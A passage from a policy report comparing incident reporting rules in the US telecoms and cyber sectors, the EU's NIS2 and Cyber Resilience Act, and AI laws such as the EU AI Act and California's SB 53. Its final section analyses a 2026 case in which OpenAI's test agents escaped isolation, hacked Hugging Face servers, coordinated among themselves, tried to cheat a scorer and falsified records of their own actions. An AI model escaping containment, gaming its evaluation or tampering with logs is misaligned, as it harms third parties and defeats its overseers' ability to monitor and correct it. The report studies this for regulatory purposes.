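Confidential reports still reach other parts of government. Since 2004 the FCC has given the Department of Homeland Security immediate access to every report, and the department can pass information to other authorities, such as state regulators. In 2021 the FCC adopted rules giving state, tribal, territorial and other federal agencies read-only access, starting in September 2022. These agencies must protect the reports and may publish only combined figures that do not identify companies. Foreign governments cannot apply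 for access, even though an outage may cut off calls to their countries.

The rules took effect on 3 January 2005, less than 11 months after the FCC proposed them. According to the FCC's *Disruptions to Communications*, a notice about their start date, the agency had just suspended the duty to report failures on high-capacity lines where one of two paths had failed and the other was still carrying the traffic. Critics of compulsory reporting can fairly cite this as a sign that the first version required too much, but the FCC was able to adjust one provision and keep the rest.

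In 2024 the FCC also made its separate disaster reporting system compulsory for many providers, in *Resilient Networks; Disruptions to Communications*. Until then, companies had reported voluntarily on the state of their networks after events such as hurricanes.

### The 2015 law on sharing cyber threats

Congress first tried to make voluntary reporting of cyberattacks legally safer for companies. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that share signs of an attack, or ways to defend against one, with the government or each other. Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026* lists limits on lawsuits over the sharing, exemption from freedom of information requests and protection for legally privileged material. The law also shields competitors from antitrust claims when they exchange warnings.

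None of this obliges a company to share anything. A bank that chooses to share can pass on the internet address an attacker used without revealing that the attacker got in.

Congress wrote the law with an expiry date and has struggled to renew it. The protections lapsed from 1 October to 12 November 2025 and from 31 January to 3 February 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). The February renewal applied retroactively to the original expiry date, as the law firm Wiley explains in *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*. The retroactive cover helped companies that had kept sharing during the lapses, but they could not have counted on it at the time. A stopgap measure has since extended the law to 11 December 2026.

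DiMolfetta (2026), in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, reports that banks, utilities and other industries want the protections extended through 2035. The House has passed a bill that would do this. In the Senate, Rand Paul, who chairs the homeland security committee, wants any long renewal to bar federal officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. The renewal of a law on technical warnings is therefore stuck in a dispute about censorship, much as the ITU's telecoms treaty was in 2012.

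The effect of the lapses is unclear. Industry groups told Congress that fast sharing depends on legal certainty. But Michael Daniel, who heads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of security companies that exchange warnings, said he had seen little change in sharing. Members of such a group already know and trust each other, so his experience may not apply to a small utility whose lawyer is deciding whether to let it share for the first time.

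The law also has no provisions specific to AI. In November 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that experts worry uncertainty over liability discourages companies from sharing information about AI tools. Renewing the 2015 law unchanged would probably not settle whether it protects a developer that reports its own AI agent's misbehaviour.

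### The attacks that changed opinion

SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) traces compulsory reporting to the SolarWinds and Colonial Pipeline attacks. In December 2020 the security company FireEye disclosed that intruders had broken into its network. It then found that they had entered through SolarWinds software, which many federal agencies also used. FireEye had no legal duty to tell the government, so officials learned of a spying campaign against their own departments because the company chose to disclose its breach.

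On 7 May 2021 Colonial Pipeline shut down a pipeline that supplied much of the east coast's fuel, after criminals locked some of its computers. The company told the FBI but did not directly contact CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. Four days later, CISA's acting director told senators that the FBI had brought in his agency, which was still waiting for technical details it could use to warn others. Colonial had paid a ransom of about $4.4 million on the first day, and its chief executive confirmed this publicly on 19 May.

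The two cases showed that the government depended on victims' goodwill to learn of attacks, but not how many it was missing. In January 2023 the FBI announced that it had secretly accessed the systems of a ransomware group called Hive and found that only about 20% of the group's victims had reported to law enforcement. By then Congress had already passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which President Biden signed on 15 March 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine that February had raised fears of attacks on American infrastructure.

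### What CIRCIA requires

CIRCIA will apply to organisations in sectors such as energy, water, health and finance, and CISA must write a rule defining its exact scope. These organisations will have to report a substantial cyber incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. They must also update their reports when they learn something important. Under these deadlines, Colonial would have had to report the payment by 8 May and the attack by about 10 May.

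The ransom deadline is shorter because a payment is easy to recognise and investigators may be able to trace the money before the criminals move it. An incident takes longer to identify, so the 72-hour clock starts when the victim reasonably believes one has occurred, even without proof. A deadline that starts at discovery, like this one, would not have exposed the SolarWinds intruders any sooner.

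The statute contains a fairly broad safe harbour. Regulators generally cannot punish a company based on information they obtained only from its report. Nobody can sue the company for filing the report or use the report as evidence in court, and the public cannot get it through a freedom of information request. Customers can still sue over the breach itself and obtain the facts by other means.

If CISA suspects that a company has failed to report, it first asks the company for information. If it gets no adequate answer within 72 hours, it can issue a subpoena. The Attorney General can then ask a court to enforce the subpoena, and the court can punish a refusal as contempt. CISA may also pass the subpoenaed information to regulators or prosecutors if it suggests grounds for action. A company is therefore better protected if it reports on time than if it waits for CISA to find out.

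### Where the rule stands in December 2026

The duties do not yet bind any company, because they take effect only when CISA's rule does. CISA published its proposal in April 2024 and missed the October 2025 legal deadline for finishing the rule. It moved its target to May 2026, as CyberScoop reported, and then to September. On 1 October it sent the final rule to the White House for review. The rule was still pending on 4 December 2026, according to the White House's list of rules under review, *Executive Order Review Search Results*.

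The text of the final rule is not public. According to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026), only civilian federal agencies must report incidents to CISA for now. Other organisations can report voluntarily, and in November CISA gave them a more detailed form. The government still relies on these voluntary reports more than four and a half years after Congress decided they were not enough.

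### Industry's objections

Much of the delay comes from disagreement over scope. CISA estimated in 2024 that its proposal would cover about 316,000 organisations, many of which have no round-the-clock security team. Companies say the paperwork would take specialists away from containing an attack. CISA told CyberScoop that it was using the delay to consider reducing the burden. It could exempt more small organisations, but some of them run the only hospital or water system in their area.

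Utilities complain more about duplication. One incident can require reports to several federal agencies with different deadlines and definitions, according to Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization*, a consultancy's account of a government panel and CISA's public meetings. Wei and Heim described the same patchwork, and CIRCIA could add to it. The law partly addresses this by exempting a company from reporting to CISA if it must already send another federal agency substantially similar information on a similar timetable, provided the two agencies have agreed to share it. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, has said that "a lot of attention" went into fitting the final rule around existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). Companies cannot check this until they see the rule's text. Wiley's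 *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* advised them in October to keep pressing the White House on duplication.

Companies also worry that reports will expose their weaknesses. The confidentiality rules are meant to keep reports from competitors and litigants, but they don't prevent theft. In January 2024 hackers got into a CISA system that held security information about chemical plants. CISA found no evidence that they had taken any data, but the breach showed that a central collection of information about weaknesses is an attractive target. The FCC faced a similar objection in 2004 and planned to encrypt the reports it sent to Homeland Security. An agency can also limit the damage from a theft by collecting only the details it needs.

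### Why the FCC moved faster

Both changes followed evidence that voluntary reports were incomplete. The FCC had the better evidence, because its trial measured how many companies took part and showed what they left blank in their reports. Congress had two alarming cases but no comparable trial. The September 2001 attacks then gave the FCC's change, and the Colonial shutdown gave Congress's, an urgency that participation figures alone would probably not have created.

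The FCC and CISA differed mainly in legal authority. The FCC could already regulate communications companies under a 1934 law and had 12 years of experience with landline reports. CISA had no general power to make private companies report, so Congress had to create one. CISA then had to write a single rule for industries as different as dams and banks. New legal authority can therefore take years to produce any reports, especially if the legislature leaves the hardest definitions to an agency.

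In one respect, the outage rules are a closer model for AI than CIRCIA is. They require telephone companies to report failures of their own systems, while CIRCIA mostly covers victims reporting what someone else did to them. A developer whose agent breaks into a stranger's network would also be reporting a failure of its own system.

An AI developer is also like a telephone company in that its government can compel it to report. No international body has comparable authority over countries.

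## Cross-border cyber incident reporting in the European Union

The European Union comes closest to having such authority. Its laws require companies to report cyber incidents and governments to share some of those reports with each other. If a government fails to put one of these laws into effect, the European Commission, the EU's executive, can take that government to court.

### From telephone outages to NIS2

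Like the United States, the EU started incident reporting with telecoms. A 2009 reform required operators to report serious security incidents to their national regulators, which sent yearly summaries to the Commission and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. *Telecom Security Incidents 2024* (Naydenov, Rodrigues Carvalho and Taurins, 2025), which analyses these summaries, notes that a 2018 law extended the rules to internet services such as WhatsApp and Skype.

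The 2016 Network and Information Systems (NIS) Directive extended incident reporting to industries such as energy, transport, finance and health. A directive is an EU law that each member state must write into its own legislation. This one gave governments wide discretion over which companies to cover and what those companies had to report. Their choices differed so much that the EU replaced the directive in December 2022 with NIS2, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2022/2555* (2022). NIS2 generally covers every medium-sized or large organisation in the listed sectors, so governments no longer choose most of them individually. Telecoms reporting moved under NIS2 in October 2024.

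### One outage in three countries

Suppose a cloud provider run from Belgium installs a faulty update on a Monday morning, and hospitals in Belgium, Italy and Croatia lose access to patient records. The provider notices at 10am.

The provider first has to decide whether the incident is "significant". Under NIS2, this means that it has caused, or could cause, severe disruption to the organisation's services, financial loss to the organisation or considerable damage to others. This outage clearly qualifies, even if the hospitals coped well with paper records. If an engineer had caught the faulty update before installing it, the provider could have voluntarily reported a near miss.

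The general test has no numerical threshold like the FCC's 900,000 user-minutes, so companies and regulators in different countries can disagree about borderline cases. To reduce these disagreements, the directive required the Commission to write more precise tests for cloud providers and several other digital businesses.

| Time | What happens under NIS2 |
|---|---|
| Monday, 10am | The provider becomes aware of the incident, which starts the reporting clock |
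| By Tuesday, 10am | The provider sends the Belgian CSIRT an early warning that flags any suspected crime or possible effects abroad |
| By Wednesday, 10am, where possible | The CSIRT replies with initial feedback, and with advice if the provider asks for it |
| By Thursday, 10am | The provider sends a fuller notification with a first assessment of severity and impact |
| Within a month of that notification | The provider sends a final report on the likely root cause, the repairs and the effects abroad |

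If the outage is still going on when the final report is due, the provider sends a progress report instead, and then sends the final report within a month of dealing with the incident. The CSIRT's duty to reply by a deadline is also useful. Services Australia had no deadline for answering OpenAI's email.

A cloud provider reports only in the country where it makes its main cybersecurity decisions, here Belgium, while a telephone company would report in every country where it provided the failed service. The Italian and Croatian hospitals may also have to report the disruption to their own authorities, who could then learn of the outage before Belgium tells them.

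Belgium must still inform both countries and ENISA "without undue delay", while protecting the provider's confidential information. The radio procedure has no such duty. NIS2 sets deadlines in hours for companies, but none for governments at this step. The duty to inform also applies only "where appropriate", and no government has to share information if that would harm its essential security interests. A Belgian official could therefore delay the warning for several days without clearly breaking the rules.

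ENISA receives less information about purely domestic incidents. Every three months, each country sends it a summary with anonymised totals that include near misses, and ENISA reports its findings to governments twice a year. ENISA cannot tell from these totals whether small outages in different countries had the same cause.

NIS2 also gives companies a modest safe harbour, since reporting an incident cannot by itself increase their liability. The American law CIRCIA goes further and bars the use of reports made under it as evidence in court.

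### The CSIRTs Network and EU-CyCLONe

The CSIRTs Network is one of two EU networks that could help with the outage. It connects the national response teams, which exchange technical information. The Belgian team could use it to explain which update had failed and how to reverse it, and the Italian team could ask the others to discuss a joint response.

EU-CyCLONe connects the officials who manage large cyber crises in each country. They would be involved if, for example, the outage spread and hospitals across Europe had to cancel operations. They assess the consequences, develop a shared understanding of the crisis and help ministers make decisions. ENISA provides the secretariat for both networks.

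Neither network can order the provider to reverse the update or Belgium to hand over the provider's logs. National authorities, however, can set a company a deadline to fix a problem, make it warn the people affected and seek a fine. If a major company ignores them, they can ask for its chief executive to be temporarily banned from acting as a manager. In the example, Belgium would have these powers over the provider, and Italy would generally have to ask Belgium to use them.

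It can also be hard to tell when a situation is serious enough for crisis management. *Cyber Activity Balance 2025*, by EuRepoC, a research group that tracks cyber operations, found that attacks on EU targets fell slightly in number but affected more targets. Many of these attacks stayed below the threshold for a "large-scale" incident, but together they strained services. As part of its response, the Commission proposed in January 2026 to give ENISA a more active role in both networks and make it a hub for shared situational awareness, as Bendiek, Hemmelskamp and Rottinger explain in the accompanying paper.

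### What countries report to ENISA

National authorities reported 188 major telecom incidents to ENISA in 2024, up from 156 in 2023. According to Naydenov and colleagues, none of the 188 was cross-border. This may be accurate, because many outages have local causes. Cut cables, for example, contributed to 41 of the incidents. But an operator that serves several countries reports in each of them, so one failure could also appear as several domestic incidents. Either way, the figures provide almost no evidence of how well governments warn each other.

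Only one of the 188 reports was about a near miss. If near misses are even close to as common as in the estimates that Wei and Heim cite, ENISA hears of almost none of them. The telecom regulators had agreed to concentrate on outages, so the low number is not evidence that operators were hiding near misses.

Trends are also hard to interpret. The number of user-hours lost to outages fell from 3.9 billion in 2023 to 1.7 billion in 2024, even though the number of reports rose. Naydenov and colleagues suggest that networks may have become more resilient, but they warn that most countries have lowered their reporting thresholds in recent years, which by itself produces more reports.

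The totals depend heavily on each industry's rules. Financial firms reported over 3,000 major incidents in 2025 under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), according to Global Relay's *ICT risk increasingly borderless*. That is about 16 times the telecom total for 2024, but there are far more financial firms than telecom operators and DORA has its own definition of a major incident. In Belgium, notifications from all sectors rose by nearly 70% in 2025, to 635. The Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium's *More attacks, more reporting* (2026) attributes the rise partly to NIS2, DORA and better detection, and partly to growing pressure from attackers.

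Otmar Lendl of CERT.at, Austria's national response team, wrote in *Incident Reporting* (2026) that he did not think the EU-wide statistics were "fit for decision making". He had heard that one medium-sized country received even fewer reports than Austria, and he pointed out that a small country with low reporting thresholds could outweigh larger ones in the totals. In 2025, malicious actions suddenly overtook system failures as the main cause of reported incidents, and ENISA did not explain why. Lendl noted that voluntary reports in Austria involve malicious activity much more often than compulsory ones do. A change in the mix of voluntary and compulsory reports could therefore have caused much of the shift.

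His evidence of under-reporting is second-hand, but outsiders cannot check it because ENISA does not publish figures by country. As a reasonable compromise, he suggested showing how reports per head vary across the 27 countries without naming them.

Some industries are also less able to notice incidents. *ENISA NIS360* (Skritaite, Philippou and Komzaite-Kraujale, 2026) rated banking, electricity and telecoms as the best prepared. It rated rail, drinking water and waste water as less prepared than their importance to society warrants.

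### Late national laws

Governments had until 17 October 2024 to write NIS2 into national law. Six weeks later, 23 of the 27 had not fully done so, according to the European Commission's *The Commission calls on 23 Member States to fully transpose the NIS2* (2024). Belgium, Italy and Croatia were among the four that had, so reporting the imaginary outage would have gone less smoothly in almost any other member state.

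In July 2026 the Commission took Ireland, Spain, France and the Netherlands to the EU's Court of Justice. The Record's *EU takes member states to court over unimplemented cybersecurity law* reports that the Commission asked for a lump sum from each country and daily penalties until they comply. The professional services firm Aon estimates that Ireland could have to pay €2.8 million plus the daily fines, according to The Irish Times' *Ireland facing €2.8m penalty plus daily fines* (2026). That lump sum is small for a national government, so the daily fines would probably put more pressure on Ireland to act.

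Ireland's delay affects other countries because many American technology companies run their European businesses from there. A cloud company based in Dublin would report to the Irish authorities even if most of its customers were in Germany. Countries without a NIS2 law may still collect reports under older rules, as Austria was doing in February 2026, but those rules may set different deadlines. ENISA's *Incident Reporting*, a short guide for companies, notes that even countries with a NIS2 law can set some of the details themselves.

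### Reporting flaws in products

The Cyber Resilience Act adds reporting duties for companies that make hardware and software. It is a regulation, so it applies directly in every member state. Ireland's manufacturers therefore had to comply from the first day, even though the country was late to implement NIS2. The reporting duties began on 11 September 2026 (NCSC Ireland, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026), while most of the Act's other requirements start in December 2027.

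The law firm Freshfields explains that manufacturers must report a vulnerability in a product if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it. They must also report severe incidents, such as one that could let someone insert harmful code into the product. Manufacturers must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72, according to itcko's *Cyber Resilience Act*.

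Manufacturers file each report once, on a single platform that ENISA runs. The report goes to ENISA and a national CSIRT at the same time, as ComplexDiscovery describes. The CSIRT must then share it without delay with its counterparts in every EU country where the product is available. In exceptional cases, the CSIRT can delay sharing on cybersecurity grounds, which the European Commission defined more closely in December 2025. A delay might be sensible if details of an unrepaired flaw could leak to attackers.

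This should make warnings more reliable than they are under NIS2. An official handling the hospital outage would have to work out which countries it affected, while a CSIRT with a report about a popular phone can assume that every member state needs to know. The same approach could work for a widely used AI model. It is too early to judge the platform's performance. Manufacturers had little time to prepare for it, since it was still not live at the end of June, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *With Reporting Due on 11 September 2026, ENISA's Single Reporting Platform* (2026).

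Neither NIS2 nor the Cyber Resilience Act would clearly have required OpenAI to report the Medicare break-in if the portal had belonged to an EU government. NIS2 would have put the duty on the agency that ran the portal, and the agency did not know about the intrusion. The Cyber Resilience Act puts the duty on the maker of a flawed product, and an AI agent that breaks in without being told to may not count as a "malicious actor" under the Act. The EU AI Act has separate reporting rules for AI developers.

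### Overlapping reports

One event can trigger several of these laws at once. Evans and Noro (2026), in *Defragmenting international cybersecurity regulations*, a paper from the London School of Economics (LSE) and Sciences Po, give the example of a breach at an EU bank. By their account, the bank could have to send three reports:

- DORA requires a report to the financial supervisor within four hours of classifying the incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after discovering it.
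- NIS2 requires an early warning to the national CSIRT within 24 hours.
- The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a report to the data protection authority within 72 hours if the breach involves personal data.

Evans and Noro argue that reporting the same attack on different forms takes skilled staff away from dealing with it and leads to copying errors. Microsoft, which has to follow many of these reporting rules, supported their work.

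The bank example somewhat overstates the problem. NIS2 gives way to equivalent rules for a particular industry, and it treats DORA as those rules for financial firms, so the bank should not have to send the second report. Many digital businesses also report under only one country's version of NIS2, as the Belgian cloud provider did, although Evans and Noro warn that a company operating across the EU could face up to 27. A large software company that also runs cloud services could still have to report a single attack under NIS2, the Cyber Resilience Act and the GDPR.

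Evans and Noro want regulators to agree on common thresholds, forms and deadlines, and they describe 72 hours as a model for the first notification. A 72-hour deadline would give companies more time to check their facts, but in the hospital outage it would let the provider wait until Thursday instead of Tuesday to warn anyone. It would be better to keep a very short early warning and align the longer reports that follow.

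In May 2026, governments agreed on common templates for NIS2 incident reports, according to the European Commission's *NIS2 Cooperation Group adopts common templates for incident reporting* (2026). MLex's *EU cyber agencies back common cybersecurity incident reporting templates* (2026) adds that the templates should become compulsory.

As part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law, the Commission has also proposed a single entry point where a company could file one report for several authorities. This would save companies from filling in several forms, but they would still have to check each law's threshold and deadline unless lawmakers aligned those too. The package was still a proposal in May 2026, according to CADE's *EU cybersecurity group agrees common templates for NIS2 incident reporting*. A separate proposal from January would change parts of NIS2, including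 its definitions and its rules on reporting ransomware, according to a Council of the EU document.

### What other regions lack

Other countries could easily copy the NIS2 deadlines, templates and duty to warn neighbours into a treaty, but reproducing the institutions that support them would be harder. Belgium and Italy share laws on data protection and confidentiality, so Belgian officials have a good idea of how Italy must treat information they send. If Belgium had never put the duty to warn into national law, the Commission could have taken it to court. Lithuania had no comparable way to make Russia stop its radio interference.

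The EU also has a permanent agency, ENISA, to do the routine work. ENISA committed about €26.7 million in 2025, according to its *Consolidated Annual Activity Report 2025* (2026). In the same report, its management board acknowledged that there would be "no common situational awareness" without member states' support. A group of poorer countries might struggle to pay for such an agency, and it would still depend on what their governments chose to send.

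The size of the EU's market also gives it influence over foreign companies. A cloud provider with no office in the EU must appoint a representative there if it offers services to EU customers, so that at least one national authority has someone to contact. A small country that made the same demand alone would risk losing the service.

Africa's experience suggests that a regional agreement can develop slowly without similar institutions. The African Union adopted the Malabo Convention on cybersecurity and personal data in 2014. According to Evans and Noro, it came into force only in 2023 and binds the 16 countries that have ratified it. They suggest that countries could instead recognise each other's reporting authorities, much as the EU recognises some foreign data protection laws. A company could then file one standard report with an authority that the others trusted. This would not require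 a shared court, but governments would have to rely on each other to pass reports on.

The EU's duty to warn applies only between member states. National CSIRTs may share information with teams outside the EU, and the EU can sign agreements that let non-EU countries take part in some of its networks' work. But if the cloud outage had also hit hospitals in Morocco, NIS2 would not have required Belgium to tell the Moroccan government.

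## AI incident reporting laws and the Hugging Face breach

The EU AI Act's reporting rules for AI developers had their first serious test in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI told EU regulators about the breach, though lawyers disagree about whether it had to. California's AI incident reporting law was also in force, but state officials concluded that it didn't cover the breach.

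### How the breach came to light

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, so it had turned off some of their safeguards and tried to isolate the models from the internet. They escaped on 8 July, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. From 11 to 13 July, the models used weaknesses in Hugging Face's systems and login details that other people had left exposed online to take over parts of the company's infrastructure. They ran their own code on 41 production servers, collected credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's forensic analysis found about 17,600 automated actions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

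Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. It announced the breach on 16 July, and ITPro reports that the company warned of exposed internal datasets and user credentials. It had contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI realised its own models were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer checking whether its data was safe. On 19 July a monitoring alert led OpenAI's staff to investigate the agents, and the next day they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' saved files. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials while responding to the breach. OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July that its models were probably involved, and told the public on 21 July.

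This was much faster than OpenAI's notice to Australia about the Medicare breach. But OpenAI would have gained very little by staying silent, because Hugging Face had already disclosed the breach publicly and called the FBI, and its investigators had come across the name of an OpenAI server.

OpenAI was slower to act on earlier warnings. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent reach the internet without permission. Agents in a separate training run used other people's exposed login details to create a repository on Hugging Face, more than six weeks before the main breach. On 27 June, an alert led staff to agents that were probing the internal network, but the staff let the test continue. On 5 July, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of an internal service. OpenAI took the service offline and reported the flaw to its maker, JFrog, then resumed cyber tests on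 7 July. The agents reached the internet again the next day. OpenAI acknowledges that some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

### The limits of METR's investigation

OpenAI let three outside researchers study the incident: two from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They published their findings on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's report. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had found a way to exchange messages, and around 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat, whereas early accounts had said they were trying to steal the answers.

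The researchers had six days on OpenAI's premises, and OpenAI set the scope. They mostly examined what the agents did from 7 to 13 July and why. The scope excluded OpenAI's own investigation, its planned fixes and the earlier incidents in training. The only public explanation of why staff let the test continue after the June alert therefore comes from OpenAI. Those staff decisions matter most for a reporting law because they determine whether anyone outside the company hears about a problem in time.

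OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published findings. The researchers stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where their report noted it. They took no fee but used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. They also admitted that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in had affected some of their decisions about the text. An investigator with legal powers would have less reason to worry about being invited back.

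The evidence was also hard to check because it included about 1,300 extremely long transcripts, and the researchers had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that they described as often unreliable. For the most serious incidents, METR wants independent researchers to be able to run the models involved, interview staff and examine training data. The Decoder notes that this could take weeks or months.

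### What the EU requires

The AI Act contains two duties to report. Under Article 55, companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act describes as posing "systemic risk", must report serious incidents "without undue delay". They report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, and to national authorities where appropriate. The duty has applied since August 2025, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, but the AI Office could enforce it only from 2 August 2026, about three weeks after the breach.

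Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to report incidents to the authorities of the member state where they happened. The EU has postponed its main rules for high-risk systems, and a related duty to assess effects on fundamental rights now starts on 2 December 2027, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Article 73 relies on the same classification of systems, so reporting for job-screening software and similar systems should in practice start then too. Article 73 would probably not have covered the Hugging Face breach anyway, because OpenAI was testing general-purpose models rather than selling a high-risk system.

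Both duties depend on the Act's definition of a serious incident, which is an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" at least one of these outcomes:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The Act's definition is narrower than the OECD's in places. The OECD counts any disruption of critical infrastructure but, read literally, the Act might not count a blackout that engineers repaired within a day, unless it also hurt someone or caused serious damage.

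The Commission published draft guidance on the definition in September 2025, but Freshfields notes that it covers Article 73, not Article 55. Frontier developers get more precise instructions from the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary rulebook that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists the Code's deadlines for a first report.

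| Type of harm | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights (the files that make up the trained model) | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

A developer may submit an incomplete first report if it records what is missing, and it then sends updates every four weeks.

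The five-day deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches is odd, because the Act's definition doesn't mention them. The Code's drafters evidently expected developers to report these breaches, but the Code is voluntary and meant to explain the Act, so it cannot add to what the Act requires.

### Whether OpenAI had to report the breach

Herbosch and Bastians (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that the breach was reportable under the Act but that future incidents might not be. Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the breach probably was not reportable, because Article 2(8) exempts testing before a model goes on the market.

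The model that did most of the damage was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* similarly argues that Article 55's duties apply only once a model is on the market. On this reading, a developer could avoid those duties by not releasing its most dangerous models.

But according to OpenAI's report, the breach also involved agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of a model that OpenAI sells. One of them ran its code on a Hugging Face production server, and others read private data. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the EU market by 11 July, the exemption for testing before release should not cover it, even though OpenAI was running it with fewer safeguards than customers get. This seems to be the best argument that Article 55 applied, but it would not apply to a future breach that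 involved only unreleased models.

The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The AI Office could argue that the test became real-world testing when the agents entered a real company's servers. However, the Act defines such testing as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and OpenAI did not intend to test anything on Hugging Face.

Even if Article 55 covered the models, the breach had to cause one of the four harms. Nobody died, and Hugging Face is not obviously critical infrastructure. Taking over servers and copying private code might count as serious harm to property, and exposing user credentials might breach data protection obligations, but both arguments stretch the wording. Fischer and Presta note that the Commission has said serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches. That supports a duty to report, but the guidance isn't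 binding, so a court could disagree.

The case for reporting the breach is a little stronger than the case against, because a model on the market was involved and the Commission's interpretation covers breaches of this kind. A developer would still have had a respectable legal argument for not reporting it.

### What OpenAI told the EU, and what followed

OpenAI did inform the AI Office. An unsigned article, *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, quotes a Commission official as saying on 31 July that both companies had told the Commission about their incidents before they became public. In Anthropic's case, a model had entered the systems of three outside organisations during tests. The article is a weak source, but Reuters also reported talks that day in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. If the official was right, OpenAI notified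 the EU by 21 July, well before the Code's five-day deadline, assuming the deadline ran from 20 July, when OpenAI linked its agents to the breach.

It isn't clear whether OpenAI thought the law required this notice, or the separate incident report it filed after its agents took over a German wiki. Nothing was stolen in the wiki case, and The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that nobody has explained which obligation the report was meant to satisfy. OpenAI's willingness to report doubtful cases is encouraging, but other developers might not.

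Both companies had voluntarily given the AI Office documents, which it judged insufficient, according to Euronews reporting cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). In October, the AI Office sent them formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the office's first requests under the new powers covered security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. According to Uuk, the Commission also asked how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had since changed their practices.

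The Commission has not opened formal proceedings, although several news reports call this an investigation. Stanciuc (2026) reported on 6 December, in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, that officials were still assessing the replies. People who spoke to Bloomberg said proceedings could begin in December or slip to January. A company found to have broken the rules could be fined up to 3% of its yearly sales.

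Those people said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission could fine OpenAI on that basis without settling whether it had to report the breach, which could leave other developers unsure when they must report. OpenAI could object that the breach took place before the AI Office had the power to impose fines.

### Why California did not require a report

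SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, has clearer scope than the EU rules. It applies to frontier models whether or not the developer has released them, so a company cannot escape it by pointing out that it was running an internal test. The difficulty is its definition of a critical safety incident, which has four branches:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or bodily injury
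- "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk"
- "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury"
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage. According to GovAI, California officials said the Hugging Face breach did not meet the reporting threshold, which fits the law's wording. OpenAI had plainly lost control of its agents, but the third branch requires someone to be hurt, and there is no sign that the damage came near a billion dollars.

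The fourth branch is harder to rule out because it does not require injury. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had researched ways to alter or delete the records of their own actions, and had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts examined. The test was designed to measure hacking, not deception. But the falsifications were small, and the agents were mainly trying to fool an automated scorer. The branch also requires showing that the agents' behaviour materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. Hundreds of agents joining an attack on a real company is some evidence of that, but a developer deciding whether to report itself could easily conclude otherwise.

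SB 53 usually gives developers 15 days from discovery to report an incident. If a reportable incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The shorter deadline applies only to reportable incidents, so it would not have covered the Hugging Face breach either.

From the start of 2027, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 will require reports within 72 hours. Fischer and Presta find that both use essentially the same definition as California, and that no breakout so far has clearly met it. The shorter deadline would have mattered only if the breach had qualified. If it had, and all three laws had applied in July 2026, OpenAI would have had until 23 July to report to New York and Illinois and until 4 August to report to California.

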